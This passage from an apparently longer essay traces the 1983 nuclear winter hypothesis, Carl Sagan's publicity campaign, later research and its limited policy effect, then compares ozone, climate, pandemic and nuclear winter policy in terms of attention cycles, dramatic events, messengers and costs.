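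The most surprising result was that a small war, with only 100 megatons exploded over major cities, could keep the land below freezing for months, because the smoke would have an optical depth of more than 2 for weeks. Optical depth, τ, measures how strongly a cloud blocks light. When the sun is overhead, the share of direct sunlight that passes straight through is e^−τ. This is about 14 percent at a depth of 2, but would be about 82 percent with a tenth as much smoke. A modest error in the estimated amount of smoke could therefore greatly change the predicted climate.

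The result for the small, 100-megaton war also depended on assuming that 3.3 percent of the material burned in inner cities would become smoke, compared with 1.1 percent in the main scenario.

### The campaign

Sagan, an astronomer at Cornell University, was one of the best-known scientists in America because of his television series *Cosmos*. According to Smithsonian magazine, he contributed little of the science in the paper, but his colleagues needed his fame. Three of them worked at a NASA research centre whose director feared offending the Reagan administration. Sagan persuaded him to drop his objections.

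| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1983 | Almost 100 scientists discuss the findings at a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The organisers of a public conference hire a public relations firm. |
| October 30 | Sagan describes nuclear winter in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers. |
| October 31 to November 1 | The public conference takes place in Washington. |
| November 20 | The ABC network broadcasts *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear war. |
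| December 23 | The scientific paper appears in *Science*. |
| Winter 1983–84 | Sagan sets out the policy implications in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. |

Sagan told *Parade* readers in *Nuclear Winter* (1983) that even a small nuclear war could bring months of cold and darkness, and that human extinction was a real possibility. Powell puts the magazine's readership at 80 million. A box headed "Something you can do" suggested writing to Reagan and to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and *Parade* offered to deliver the letters.

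The most detailed account of the publicity comes from a hostile source, Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985). The libertarian magazine reported that the campaign cost $100,000. It also quoted the head of the public relations firm, who said that the American invasion of Grenada, days before the conference, had turned out to help. Military restrictions gave reporters there little to write about, so they came home looking for another story. Hilgartner and Bosk's account of how problems compete for space in the news explains this luck well.

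About 500 people and 100 media representatives attended the Washington conference. Sagan presented the climate findings, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich presented their likely effects on living things. A satellite link connected the audience with scientists in Moscow for 90 minutes. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had done their own calculations with a crude model that, unlike the American one, could represent winds moving around the globe. It showed temperatures 15 to more than 40°C lower over much of the world 40 days after a war.

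*The Day After* had separate origins. Brandon Stoddard, an ABC executive, had the idea after seeing a film about an accident at a nuclear power plant, and the director, Nicholas Meyer, signed on in 1982. About 100 million Americans watched the film, which follows ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri through a nuclear attack and its aftermath. It dealt with blast, burns and radioactive fallout, but Sagan told viewers about nuclear winter in a televised discussion straight afterwards. Reagan had seen the film in October and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He added that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent, so the film did not turn him against nuclear weapons as such.

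*Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan's essay for policymakers in *Foreign Affairs*, proposed a rough threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads, above which a war could cause a nuclear winter. The two superpowers had about 18,000 strategic warheads, the type meant for each other's homelands, so Sagan called for a cut of more than 90 percent.

He also argued that a surprise attack had become suicidal. An attacker would need at least 2,200 warheads to destroy the other side's missiles and bases. Exploding that many would probably exceed the threshold, and the resulting winter would reach the attacker's own country even if the victim never fired back.

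Sagan could link the science to policies that others had already proposed. Advocates were promoting a freeze on new weapons and several plans for reductions, and in 1981 the former diplomat George Kennan had proposed cutting arsenals by half. In Kingdon's terms, these were existing solutions, and nuclear winter was a problem that could make them more urgent.

### Did publicity run ahead of review?

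*Reason* complained that it was very unusual to launch a publicity campaign before a study appeared in a journal, and compared the practice to manipulating the stock market. Powell writes that Sagan bypassed the normal channels of scientific review.

Sagan replied that the work had undergone an unusually thorough review. In *Parade* he said that more than 100 scientists in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union had scrutinised it. The April meeting had lasted five days, and the paper was in press at *Science* by the time he wrote for *Foreign Affairs*.

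This answers Powell's version of the complaint, since the paper was submitted to a journal, but it is a weaker answer to Reason's. Outside experts could not check the published calculations until almost eight weeks after the *Parade* article appeared, and some people at the April meeting were already planning the conference that would publicise the results. By contrast, Rowland and Molina published their paper on CFCs before they called for a ban.

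How certain Sagan sounded probably mattered more than the order of publication. The abstract of the *Science* paper described the results as "necessarily imprecise". In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan admitted that his group's model ignored the movement of smoke around the globe and that winds might make the cooling about 30 percent smaller. But he also wrote that there seemed to be no significant disagreement about the conclusions, citing a National Academy of Sciences panel that did not publish its report until December 1984. This claim made him look less reliable when disagreement appeared in the journals during 1984.

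### What later research changed

The 1983 model was one-dimensional, so it calculated temperatures at different heights but not at different locations. It spread the smoke evenly over the hemisphere from the first day of the war. Critics pointed out that real smoke would be patchy and let in more light, that the oceans would warm nearby land, and that rain would remove much of the soot. The magazine Reason reported that some weapons experts thought the paper had overestimated the smoke tenfold.

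Researchers responded with global models that included winds, rain and seasons. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) counts eleven comprehensive studies in the eight years after the paper, by more than 25 researchers in the United States, the Soviet Union, West Germany and Australia. Many found less severe cooling, but most still found significant effects worldwide.

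In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, two American climate scientists, published a reappraisal in *Foreign Affairs*, where Sagan had made his case. They described the result as more like a "nuclear fall" than a winter. They thought the cold would vary widely from place to place and would probably not kill everyone on Earth, but that it could still cause major crop failures, especially if the war came in spring.

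Government reviews did not reject the hypothesis either. The Academy panel found that severe effects were possible but that the uncertainties were very large. In 1985 Congress ordered the Defense Department to review the science and its policy implications, and asked for a second report the next year. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on the uncertainties.

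Later work undermined the claims that had made the most striking headlines: a hemisphere below freezing in summer, a catastrophe from as little as 100 megatons, and a serious chance of extinction. It also removed much of the basis for Sagan's threshold, which assumed that such a small war would produce so much smoke. But nobody disproved the central claim that smoke from burning cities could cool the climate enough to ruin harvests. Crops would fail at temperatures far above −23°C. Sagan had written that a drop of 12 to 15°C would end wheat and maize production in the United States, and that only 1°C would nearly end wheat growing in Canada.

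### Did nuclear winter change policy?

The strongest testimony comes from Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in March 1985. According to Smithsonian magazine, he told Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence on ending proliferation. In a 2000 interview with the journalist Mark Hertsgaard, Gorbachev said that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act.

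Gorbachev could have heard about the science from someone he trusted. Sagan thanks the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov in his essay for helping to organise the Soviet calculations, and Velikhov later advised Gorbachev on arms control. This resembles how Haas thought atmospheric scientists had influenced governments on ozone.

However, Gorbachev had many other reasons to want fewer weapons. Military spending was a heavy burden on a stagnating economy, and the fall in oil prices in 1986 made that burden worse. The Chernobyl nuclear accident that April gave him direct experience of radioactive contamination. He could sincerely remember nuclear winter as important even if he would have done the same without it.

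Much of the movement towards arms control had also begun before October 1983. The superpowers opened talks on medium-range missiles in 1981 and on strategic weapons in 1982. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983. Reagan said in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and he and Gorbachev adopted that wording at their first summit in 1985.

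The Soviet government publicly accepted the theory of nuclear winter, but this is poor evidence that it changed its plans. Leon Gouré, an American political scientist, told Congress in 1984 that Soviet sources used the theory only to argue that the United States should accept Soviet arms control proposals. He saw no public sign that it had affected Soviet strategy or civil defence. The Central Intelligence Agency also thought the Soviet government was using the theory for political purposes abroad. The combined American and Soviet arsenals kept growing until about 1986.

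American officials used the theory to defend policies they already supported. Reagan cited it to justify the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan to shoot down incoming missiles. The Defense Department's report of March 1985 said that the possible effects on climate only strengthened the need to prevent nuclear war, which it proposed to do by maintaining the existing deterrent. Reason magazine argued that the theory supported missile defence, civil defence and more modern weapons. Nuclear winter made nuclear war look worse to almost everyone, but it didn't settle the disagreement over how to prevent it.

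The treaties are the easiest place to look for an effect, because their terms are public. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles abolished a class of missile but did not require either side to destroy the warheads. The strategic arms treaty of 1991 allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, and the combined total of 12,000 was six times the top of Sagan's range. Neither treaty restricted attacks on cities, the main source of the smoke.

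Weapons plans are secret, so a change in targeting could have gone unnoticed. Some weapons became smaller and more accurate, which would reduce fires, but Sagan said in 1983 that this trend was already under way. Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence of a significant effect on American or Soviet policy.

Nuclear winter reached the political agenda, but the campaign was not solely responsible. Congress held its first hearing on the subject in September 1982, in response to Crutzen and Birks and more than a year before the *Parade* article. Several more hearings followed in 1984 and 1985. Congress also passed a law requiring the government to discuss joint studies with the Soviet Union, but these discussions would have led only to more research.

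The effect on public opinion is also doubtful. Powell reports that Americans' expectation of nuclear war peaked in 1982 and was already declining when *Parade* and *The Day After* reached huge audiences. The campaign may have slowed the decline, but it does not seem to have reversed it.

One possible reason is that readers could do little with the information except write a letter. Powell cites Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman's study of American high school seniors between 1975 and 1984. Students who often worried about nuclear war were more interested in politics than others, while those who thought humanity was unlikely to survive were less inclined to take part in it. A message about possible extinction could encourage either reaction.

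### Why attention faded

Scouras and colleagues work at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much of its research for the American military. They reviewed scientific studies, policy papers and government reports to find out why interest disappeared, and they suggest four causes:

1. The Cold War ended, and a large nuclear war seemed much less likely.
2. People could not agree on what to do. Disarmament looked impractical, and military planners doubted that smaller arsenals or different targets would be safe.
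3. The science remained uncertain, which gave officials who disliked the proposed policies a reason to dismiss it.
4. Opponents saw nuclear winter as political from the start, particularly because of Sagan's views on nuclear weapons.

They consider the end of the Cold War the main cause, but their own count of publications casts doubt on this. Publications peaked soon after 1983 and had dropped to one or two a year by 1987, four years before the Soviet Union broke up. The end of the Cold War can better explain why almost nobody returned to the subject between 1994 and 2006. The world still had far more than 2,000 warheads during those years, but few people expected anyone to use them.

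The earlier decline fits the second and third causes better. By 1986 the most alarming predictions looked doubtful, but the proposed remedy was still as demanding. No government could replace its nuclear deterrent with a cheap substitute, as spray-can makers had replaced CFCs. The decline resembles Downs's third stage, except that Sagan had told people at the start what a solution would require.

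Sagan's prominence made the fourth cause more damaging. Smithsonian magazine notes that the public came to associate nuclear winter with him alone, so people's opinion of him affected their opinion of the science. The conservative columnist William F. Buckley Jr. mocked him as arrogant, and supporters of missile defence attacked him because the theory threatened their case. In 1991 he damaged his credibility by warning that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt the climate of southern Asia. Most of the smoke stayed too low to do so.

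The attention also produced little that could have sustained Downs's higher plateau. Nuclear winter got reports and research grants, but no permanent agency. Most of the researchers turned to other subjects when the Defense Department and other funders did.

Few people now seem to know much about nuclear winter. In January 2023 Paul Ingram of the University of Cambridge surveyed 3,000 people in Britain and the United States. Only 3.2 percent of the British and 7.5 percent of the Americans said they had heard about it from current media or culture. Slightly more remembered it from the 1980s, but still fewer than one in ten. More people may know the phrase itself, because Ingram asked where respondents had learned about nuclear winter.

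### The revival since 2007

Research resumed in 2007, when Toon, the climate scientist Alan Robock and their colleagues modelled a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, which had both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Scientists at the American weapons laboratories Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore later studied the same scenario. The table uses the summaries by Scouras and colleagues. Its figures are only roughly comparable, because land cools much more than the global average.

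| Study | War | Cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Turco and colleagues, 1983 | United States and Soviet Union | Nearly 40°C inland; below freezing for months |
| Improved models, early 1990s | United States and Soviet Union | 10 to 20°C on land |
| Robock and colleagues, 2007 | Large war | 7 to 8°C worldwide for years; still 4°C after a decade |
| Toon, Robock and colleagues, 2007 | India and Pakistan | 1.25°C worldwide for years |
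| Los Alamos, 2018 | India and Pakistan | Small and mostly brief; no nuclear winter |
| Lawrence Livermore, 2020 | India and Pakistan | More than Los Alamos found, but shorter-lived than in some earlier studies |

The newer models of a large war show less extreme cold than the 1983 paper did but much longer cooling, because they include sunlight lifting the soot and the oceans slowly losing heat. Losing several harvests in a row could do more harm than one terrible season.

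The Los Alamos scientists used the same war and the same climate model as an earlier study that had found 1.6°C of cooling. They found less cooling because their simulated fire had less to burn and sent less soot into the upper air. Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied that this fire was not typical of fires in the crowded cities of India and Pakistan. The dispute is still about the second and third steps of the hypothesis, as in the 1980s.

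The government agency responsible for nuclear weapons funded the two laboratories' studies, while groups that favour disarmament and the foundation Open Philanthropy funded some of the others. The Livermore result fell between those of the two sides, which makes it harder to explain the disagreement by funding alone.

Crop researchers have since used the predicted weather to estimate harvests. Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues calculated in 2020 that a war between India and Pakistan could cut world production of the main crops by about 12 percent in one year, four times the largest drop on record. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a larger war between the two countries, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. These estimates depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, and on assumptions about trade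 and what people would eat.

The new research did not lead to congressional hearings like those of the 1980s, but Congress requested an independent study in its defence bill for 2021. The National Academies published the resulting study, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, on June 25, 2025 (Ross 2025). *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025) describes scientists as divided on the subject.

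The committee did no modelling and did not estimate how much any particular war would cool the climate. It proposed four scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. It thought many earlier studies had assumed wars too large for today's arsenals, and that countries would be more likely to use about half of their weapons than all of them. It also found that researchers know too little about what would burn in modern cities, how much soot the fires would produce and how much of it rain would remove. It mainly recommended improving the data and models.

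In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly began a broader assessment by voting to create an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. France, Russia and the United Kingdom opposed it. The Secretary-General appointed the panel's 21 members in July 2025. They are to examine the physical and social effects, from the first days to decades later, and report in 2027. *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers from Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, described the panel's work as still under way in November 2026. The panel can advise governments but cannot require them to change their arsenals or targets.

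## What the four risks show about attention, events, messengers and costs

Nuclear winter went from a scientific paper to a mass audience in about a year, almost as fast as ozone depletion and far faster than climate change. It is the only one of the four risks that never led to a binding measure. The ten years in the last row of the table start when each risk first received wide attention.

| | Ozone depletion | Climate change | Pandemics | Nuclear winter |
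|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert warning | 1974 | 1965 | 1989 | 1982 |
| First wide public attention | Late 1974 | Summer 1988 | 2003 | October 1983 |
| First binding measures | Oregon's spray-can ban, 1975; US ban, 1978; Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Duty to report emissions, 1992; limits on emissions, 1997 | International Health Regulations, 2005 | None |
| Delay from warning to wide attention | Months | 23 years | 14 years | About 1 year |
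| Delay from warning to binding measure | 1 year (Oregon), under 4 (US), 13 (treaty) | 27 years (reporting), 32 (limits) | 16 years | None after 44 years |
| Event | None until the ozone hole, 1985 | Drought of 1988 | SARS, bird flu, Ebola, COVID-19 | None |
| Main messengers | Rowland and Molina, NRDC, National Academy of Sciences, UNEP | Hansen, the IPCC, Thatcher | Morse, Lederberg, WHO, George W. Bush | Sagan |
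| Solution | Cheap for sprays, dearer for refrigerators | No cheap one in 1992; cheap clean electricity by the 2020s | Affordable vaccines; staff and laboratories that cost money every year | Cutting arsenals by more than 90 percent |
| Organised opponents | Chemical companies | Fossil fuel companies, oil exporters, conservative think tanks | Few before COVID-19 | Supporters of missile defence and deterrence |
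| Attention ten years on | Low | High again after the Kyoto talks | Faded, then back with Ebola a year later | Almost none |

Some of these dates are judgement calls. Legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) traces the warning about climate change to an 1896 paper, which would make the delay before the 1992 convention 96 years. For pandemics, the Bioterrorism Act of 2002 came three years before the health regulations, but Congress passed it because of the anthrax attacks.

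The delays differ mainly in how long it took experts to get wide attention for a risk. After that, governments that acted at all did so fairly soon. The health regulations took two years from that point, the American spray-can ban and the climate convention each took about four, and limits on greenhouse gas emissions took nine.

### The issue-attention cycle

Downs was right that public interest can rise suddenly. Global warming became major news within one summer, and CFCs went from an obscure paper to a television comedy within a year. He was also right that interest usually fades. His explanation for the decline, that people learn what a solution would cost them, is harder to defend.

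It fits COVID-19 best, because the public had lived with closed schools and other restrictions before it lost interest. It partly fits nuclear winter, whose proposed remedy never became easier. It may also fit the fall in American concern about climate change after 2007, when Congress was considering limits on emissions. But a recession began and Republican opposition hardened around the same time, and either could have caused the fall.

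Most of the other declines in attention had different causes. Americans lost interest in ozone after 1978, before anyone had asked them to pay more for refrigerators. SARS and Ebola left the news when the outbreaks ended, and bird flu left it when the feared pandemic didn't happen. Acid rain and the threat of nuclear war drew attention away from climate change in the mid-1980s, and COVID-19 and later wars probably did the same after 2021.

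The cost of solutions cannot easily explain why American media coverage of several environmental issues fell together in the early 1990s. Mazur (1998), in *Global Environmental Change in the News*, reports that climate change, ozone depletion, rainforest destruction and species extinction all received prominent coverage from 1987 to 1990. Coverage of all four then fell and had not recovered much by 1996, although global warming had intensified and the Clinton administration was at least outwardly sympathetic. Governments had already agreed to phase out CFCs, whereas nobody had a cheap way to replace fossil fuels, yet coverage of ozone depletion and climate change both fell. Competition from other stories, or boredom with the environment in general, explains the joint decline better.

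Attention also came back more strongly than Downs expected. Worldwide coverage of climate change was higher in 2021 than in 2007 or 2009. Ozone depletion regained attention in the mid-1980s, and pandemics did so with every serious outbreak. Only nuclear winter has stayed obscure, despite new research since 2007.

Governments sometimes bring an issue back to public attention. *Good press, bad press* (Howland, 2006), a doctoral dissertation, classified the arguments in 1,076 American news articles on ozone and climate from 1980 to 2004. Arguments about ozone peaked in the years when governments agreed on or revised the Montreal Protocol. A treaty can therefore create some of the attention that Downs expected to disappear. Scientists also announced the size of the ozone hole every October, which gave journalists a regular story.

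Americans still worried about the ozone hole when the problem was well on its way to a solution. Howland cites Gallup polls in which the share who worried about it at least a fair amount rose from 60 percent in 2004 to 68 percent in 2006. Only 62 percent worried that much about climate change.

Policy can last without much public attention, as Downs thought. The spray-can ban stayed in force through the early 1980s, when ozone drew little attention, and BARDA kept operating long after attention to bird flu had faded. But Congress cut back the 2022 clean energy credits within three years, while public worry about climate change was near its peak. Concern about nuclear winter produced no permanent agency.

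The cycle therefore describes fairly well how attention rises and falls, but does little to explain why it falls. Research on other issues has a similar gap. Nisbet (2006) observes that many studies have found waves of media attention, but few have specified or tested what drives them.

### Ten proposals and three triggers

The table lists ten proposals from the histories of the four risks, some that succeeded and some that failed, to help test the proposed triggers. "Trusted messenger" means someone the decision-makers were inclined to believe, and "affordable" means that those who had to pay could do so without much hardship.

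| Proposal | Dramatic event | Trusted messenger | Affordable solution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on CFC sprays, 1978 | No | Yes: National Academy of Sciences | Yes | Ban |
| US rules on CFCs in refrigerators and foams, 1978–84 | No | Mixed: the Academy's forecasts kept changing | No | None |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes: ozone hole | Yes: scientists and government economists | Yes, though substitutes cost more | Binding cuts |
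| Emission limits in the climate convention, 1992 | Yes: 1988 drought | Mixed: both sides cited the IPCC | No | Duty to report, no limits |
| International Health Regulations, 2005 | Yes: SARS | Yes: WHO | Yes for reporting outbreaks | Binding, without penalties |
| US pandemic flu plan, 2005–06 | Yes: bird flu in Asia | Yes: President Bush | Yes | $6.1 billion and BARDA |
| US cap on carbon emissions, 2009–10 | No | For one party only | No | Failed in the Senate |
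| US $65 billion pandemic plan, 2021–22 | Yes: COVID-19 | Weakened | Yes, compared with the harm | Not funded |
| Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | No | For one party only | Yes | Passed; partly repealed in 2025 |
| Deep nuclear cuts to prevent nuclear winter, from 1983 | No | Perhaps for Gorbachev | No | None traced to the theory |

Three of the five proposals that followed an event succeeded, as did two of the five that did not follow one. Cost makes a bigger difference, since five of the six proposals with an affordable solution succeeded and none of the four without one did. All four proposals with a clearly trusted messenger succeeded, and the Inflation Reduction Act was the only proposal that succeeded without one.

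Ten cases are too few for statistics, and some of the entries are debatable. CFC substitutes cost several times as much as CFCs, so a stricter reader might classify the ozone solution as expensive in 1987. With that change, four of the five affordable proposals succeeded, and one of the five expensive ones did. The entries for messengers are less reliable, because it is easy to conclude that people trusted a messenger after they did what the messenger asked.

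### Dramatic events

Governments can act without a dramatic event. The spray-can ban is the clearest example, and the Kyoto Protocol had no obvious trigger either. Even a major disaster can fail to produce a proportionate policy response. Congress paid for most of the bird flu plan after a few dozen deaths in Asia, but it did not fund the plan that followed COVID-19. A small or distant event may leave officials free to think about prevention, while a disaster at home uses up money, time and trust. This explanation is plausible, but it depends heavily on the contrast between bird flu and COVID-19.

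Even the ozone hole may get too much credit for the Montreal Protocol. Robert Watson, who led NASA's research on the upper atmosphere and later chaired the IPCC, told Howland that governments had based the treaty largely on theoretical projections, along with measurements of chlorine in the air. He said that proof that human activity had caused the hole led them to tighten the treaty afterwards.

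*Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, covers a wider set of cases. It lists twelve events that activists used to argue that a technology or an area of research was dangerous. It rates each event's harm and its relevance to the activists' cause, and describes the policy that followed. The events are three nuclear power accidents, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, extreme weather, the ozone hole, mad cow disease, the cloning of Dolly the sheep, the possibility that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and three scandals in medical research.

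The amount of harm does not predict the response in these cases. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did too little harm to measure, but it strengthened safety rules, and no new American nuclear plant began construction for decades. The accident was only part of the cause, since companies had cancelled many plants before it happened. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but the suspicion that it came from a laboratory accident led to no significant change in policy.

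Events also did not have to be relevant to an issue to affect it. Mad cow disease and Dolly the cloned sheep had nothing to do with genetically modified crops, and Dolly harmed nobody. Yet European opposition to such crops rose sharply between 1996 and 1999, and national bans led to what AI Impacts calls a de facto moratorium in the European Union. This fits Birkland's view that an event's effect depends on who is ready to use it. The *Exxon Valdez* spill was more typical. It led to a law requiring double hulls on oil tankers, a remedy specific to that accident, but seems to have had little to do with the growing concern about climate change.

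The list is a weak test of how often events lead to policy. It includes only events that people already regard as warnings, so it leaves out accidents that nobody used for a campaign. Mad cow disease and Dolly the sheep also share one outcome, as do the hepatitis experiments on children at Willowbrook and the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI Impacts cautions that it researched some entries less thoroughly than others. For example, it credits the ozone hole with leading to the Vienna Convention, although the convention came first.

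### A hole in a shield

The drought of 1988 and the ozone hole both made news, but the ozone hole was easier to understand. Sheldon Ungar, who had earlier explained the greenhouse scare of 1988, compared climate change with the ozone hole in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000). He began with the paradox that as specialised knowledge grows, each person is ignorant of a larger share of it. Most people therefore learn about a scientific problem only if it connects with something they already know or affects their daily lives.

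People could easily picture ozone depletion as a hole in a protective shield, letting in rays that cause skin cancer. Ungar called such images "bridging metaphors" because they link an unfamiliar problem to popular culture. The hole also created what he called a "hot crisis", a sense of immediate and concrete danger. Climate change had no comparable image, and scientists usually described its worst effects as decades away.

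Other evidence supports part of this argument. In a poll of Americans on 28 environmental problems in the winter of 1987–88, ozone depletion ranked fourteenth and the greenhouse effect twenty-fourth. Howland found that news stories on ozone gave more space to social harm, mostly skin cancer, while stories on climate gave more to economic arguments such as the cost of the Kyoto Protocol. Watson thought that "cancer" probably frightened people more than any other word.

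But fourteenth place hardly indicates a crisis, and the strictest early American measure came seven years before anyone reported an ozone hole. Europeans also heard about the ozone shield in the 1970s, but according to Sunstein most of them were relatively indifferent. Nuclear winter is a bigger problem for the argument. Anyone could picture it from its name, and it threatened every reader's life, but no one has identified a weapons policy that it changed. A good image seems to help a risk reach the public agenda, but it does much less to get a law passed.

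### Messengers

Scientists delivered much the same message about ozone and climate, but the results were very different. Howland recorded who made each argument in news articles and whether the argument favoured the relevant treaty.

| Source of arguments | Share in ozone stories | Position on Montreal | Share in climate stories | Position on Kyoto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 45% | Very strongly for | 26% | Very strongly for |
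| US government | Nearly 25% | Strongly for | 30% | Slightly against |
| Industry | 9% | Slightly for | 13% | Slightly against |

American readers of climate stories therefore heard relatively less from scientists and more from politicians and companies, many of whom disagreed with the scientists. Watson also complained that journalists gave climate sceptics as much weight as they gave the large majority of researchers.

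These figures cannot show that the choice of messenger decided the outcome, and Howland did not claim to have tested for cause and effect. When the Bush administration rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, hostile arguments filled the news because the president was making them. Still, the figures are evidence against the idea that climate scientists failed because they were less united in public than ozone scientists were.

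The messengers who influenced policy were often people whom decision-makers had no reason to distrust. Reagan's own economists supported the Montreal Protocol after admitting that they had been sceptical of environmentalists. The Academy's report influenced officials in 1976 because they had promised in advance to wait for it. Sagan was far more famous than these messengers, but the officials he needed to persuade saw him as an opponent. His fame helped him reach the public but probably made him less effective inside the government.

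Trust in the messenger is not enough when the proposed action is expensive. Thatcher was a conservative, a chemist and a head of government, but her support for action on climate change did not produce binding limits on emissions. President Johnson listened to his advisers in 1965, but they did not ask him to reduce fossil fuel use.

### Costs and benefits

Sunstein made the most direct comparison of costs. He argued that the United States supported the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol mainly because of their expected costs and benefits to Americans. He used EPA estimates for Montreal and a study by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer for Kyoto.

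| Effect on the United States | Montreal Protocol (1985 dollars) | Kyoto Protocol (1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $3,575 billion | $12 billion |
| Costs | $21 billion | $325 billion |
| Net result if all parties complied | Gain of $3,554 billion | Loss of $313 billion |
| Net result if the US acted alone | Gain of $1,352 billion | Loss of $325 billion |

By these figures, the benefits of the Montreal Protocol were about 170 times its costs, while the costs of the Kyoto Protocol were about 27 times its benefits. Montreal's estimated benefits are large because the EPA projected more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if CFC use fell by half. Kyoto's are small because the treaty set no limits for developing countries and modest ones for everyone else. Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to reduce warming by 0.03°C by 2100. They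 estimated that it would cost the United States between $91 billion and $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits.

The last row of the table is important to Sunstein's argument because, on the EPA's figures, the United States would gain from acting on ozone even if no other country did. Cooperation would increase that gain, so the country had no reason to cheat. Many people think of global pollution as a prisoner's dilemma instead, in which each country does best by letting others pay for the clean-up, although all would be better off if everyone paid.

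Sunstein also uses costs to explain why Britain and other European countries were cautious about ozone but eager to act on climate. Britain exported CFCs, and its government listened to the chemical company ICI. At Kyoto, several European promises were cheaper than they looked. German emissions in 1997 were already 10 percent below their 1990 level because industry in the former East Germany had collapsed. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, and its emissions had already fallen by 30 percent.

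One of the critics' two main objections to these figures is that they leave out what matters most. Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, point out that the damage estimates turn a small chance of catastrophe into a modest but certain loss, and suggest treating emission cuts as insurance, which people buy even when they expect to pay more than they get back. Magraw (2008), in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, calls cost-benefit analyses of Kyoto so speculative as to be meaningless, and adds that the treaty was meant as a first step. Developing countries refused to accept limits until industrial countries had shown that they would cut their own emissions, so counting only the treaty's direct effect misses its purpose.

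This objection means the figures are a poor guide to whether the United States should have joined. It weakens Sunstein's main claim less, because that claim was about how American officials saw the treaty at the time. If they also ignored the risk of catastrophe, that would help explain why they saw so little benefit.

Magraw's other objection to that claim is more serious. He was a federal official for most of the 1990s and recalls that no commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis played a strong role in American climate policy. He instead blames a Congress hostile to regulation, the George W. Bush administration's ties to the oil industry and dislike of international law, and the need for a two-thirds vote in the Senate. When a staff member asked Bush in 2001 why he would not sign the Kyoto Protocol, he reportedly answered, "It wouldn't be cool." Magraw heard this from three people who were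 there, though they remembered the exact words differently.

The dates support him on the figures themselves, since Nordhaus and Boyer published their book in 2000, three years after the Senate voted unanimously against a treaty of this kind. But the Senate did warn in its resolution of "serious harm" to the economy, including lost jobs and higher energy prices. In 1987 it had voted 80 to 2 to ask Reagan for deep cuts in CFCs. Senators did not need a precise estimate to see that a climate treaty would affect almost everything, while a CFC treaty would affect only a few products.

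Voters made a similar distinction. In a March 2006 poll that Howland cites, 68 percent of Americans wanted the federal government to do more about global warming, but only 31 percent supported taxing gasoline to reduce its use, and only 19 percent supported taxing electricity.

Costs alone do not explain which countries ratified the Kyoto Protocol, however. *The Comparative Politics of Climate Change* compares the United States and Australia, which had not ratified it, with Japan, Russia, Canada and the European Union, which had. It considers elections, policymakers' values and political institutions as well as costs. Canada's decision is especially hard to explain by costs alone. By 2003 its emissions were 24 percent above their 1990 level, compared with 13 percent in the United States, so it had further to go to meet a similar target, yet it ratified. Sunstein suggests that some governments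 treated their targets as aspirations, since the treaty had no real penalties for missing them.

He also predicted in 2007 that the United States would accept a treaty limiting emissions only if the perceived costs fell or the perceived benefits rose. Solar power has since become cheap, yet the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Lower costs may be necessary for American participation, but they have not been enough.

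### Combinations, opponents and institutions

Governments usually began with the cheapest measures. They banned CFCs in spray cans before refrigerators, required countries to report emissions before limiting them, and bought vaccines more readily than they paid for public health staff. On nuclear winter, they paid for studies but did not change their arsenals. In the ten cases, every proposal that had a low cost and a trusted messenger succeeded, with or without a dramatic event. When a dramatic event was paired with an expensive solution, the only result was the reporting duties of the 1992 convention.

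The triggers also affect one another. The expectation of regulation led companies to develop CFC substitutes, which made regulation easier to accept. Dialogue Earth reports that in 1988, after the treaty had created a market, the head of DuPont's CFC division spoke of "an opportunity for a billion-pound market". Anyone who had estimated the cost of a solution in 1980, when DuPont stopped its research, would have concluded that it was too expensive.

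This also helps to explain why opponents were a bigger obstacle in some cases than in others. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the same companies could make the replacements. Oil and coal companies had no comparable advantage in solar panels. But efforts can fail even without organised opposition. Pandemic preparedness had few open opponents before COVID-19, yet its regular budgets stagnated. The Inflation Reduction Act left out the $65 billion pandemic plan but included several times as much money for clean energy, which many companies and households could claim directly.

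Existing institutions greatly affected how quickly governments acted. American agencies could ban CFC sprays without a new act of Congress, and concern about ozone had helped create one of the powers they used. According to Capital Chemist, the EPA's John Quarles cited ozone when he asked Congress for a law on toxic substances. In 1977 Congress also allowed the EPA to regulate anything that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the stratosphere and so endanger public health. This wording let officials act on a forecast before damage was proven.

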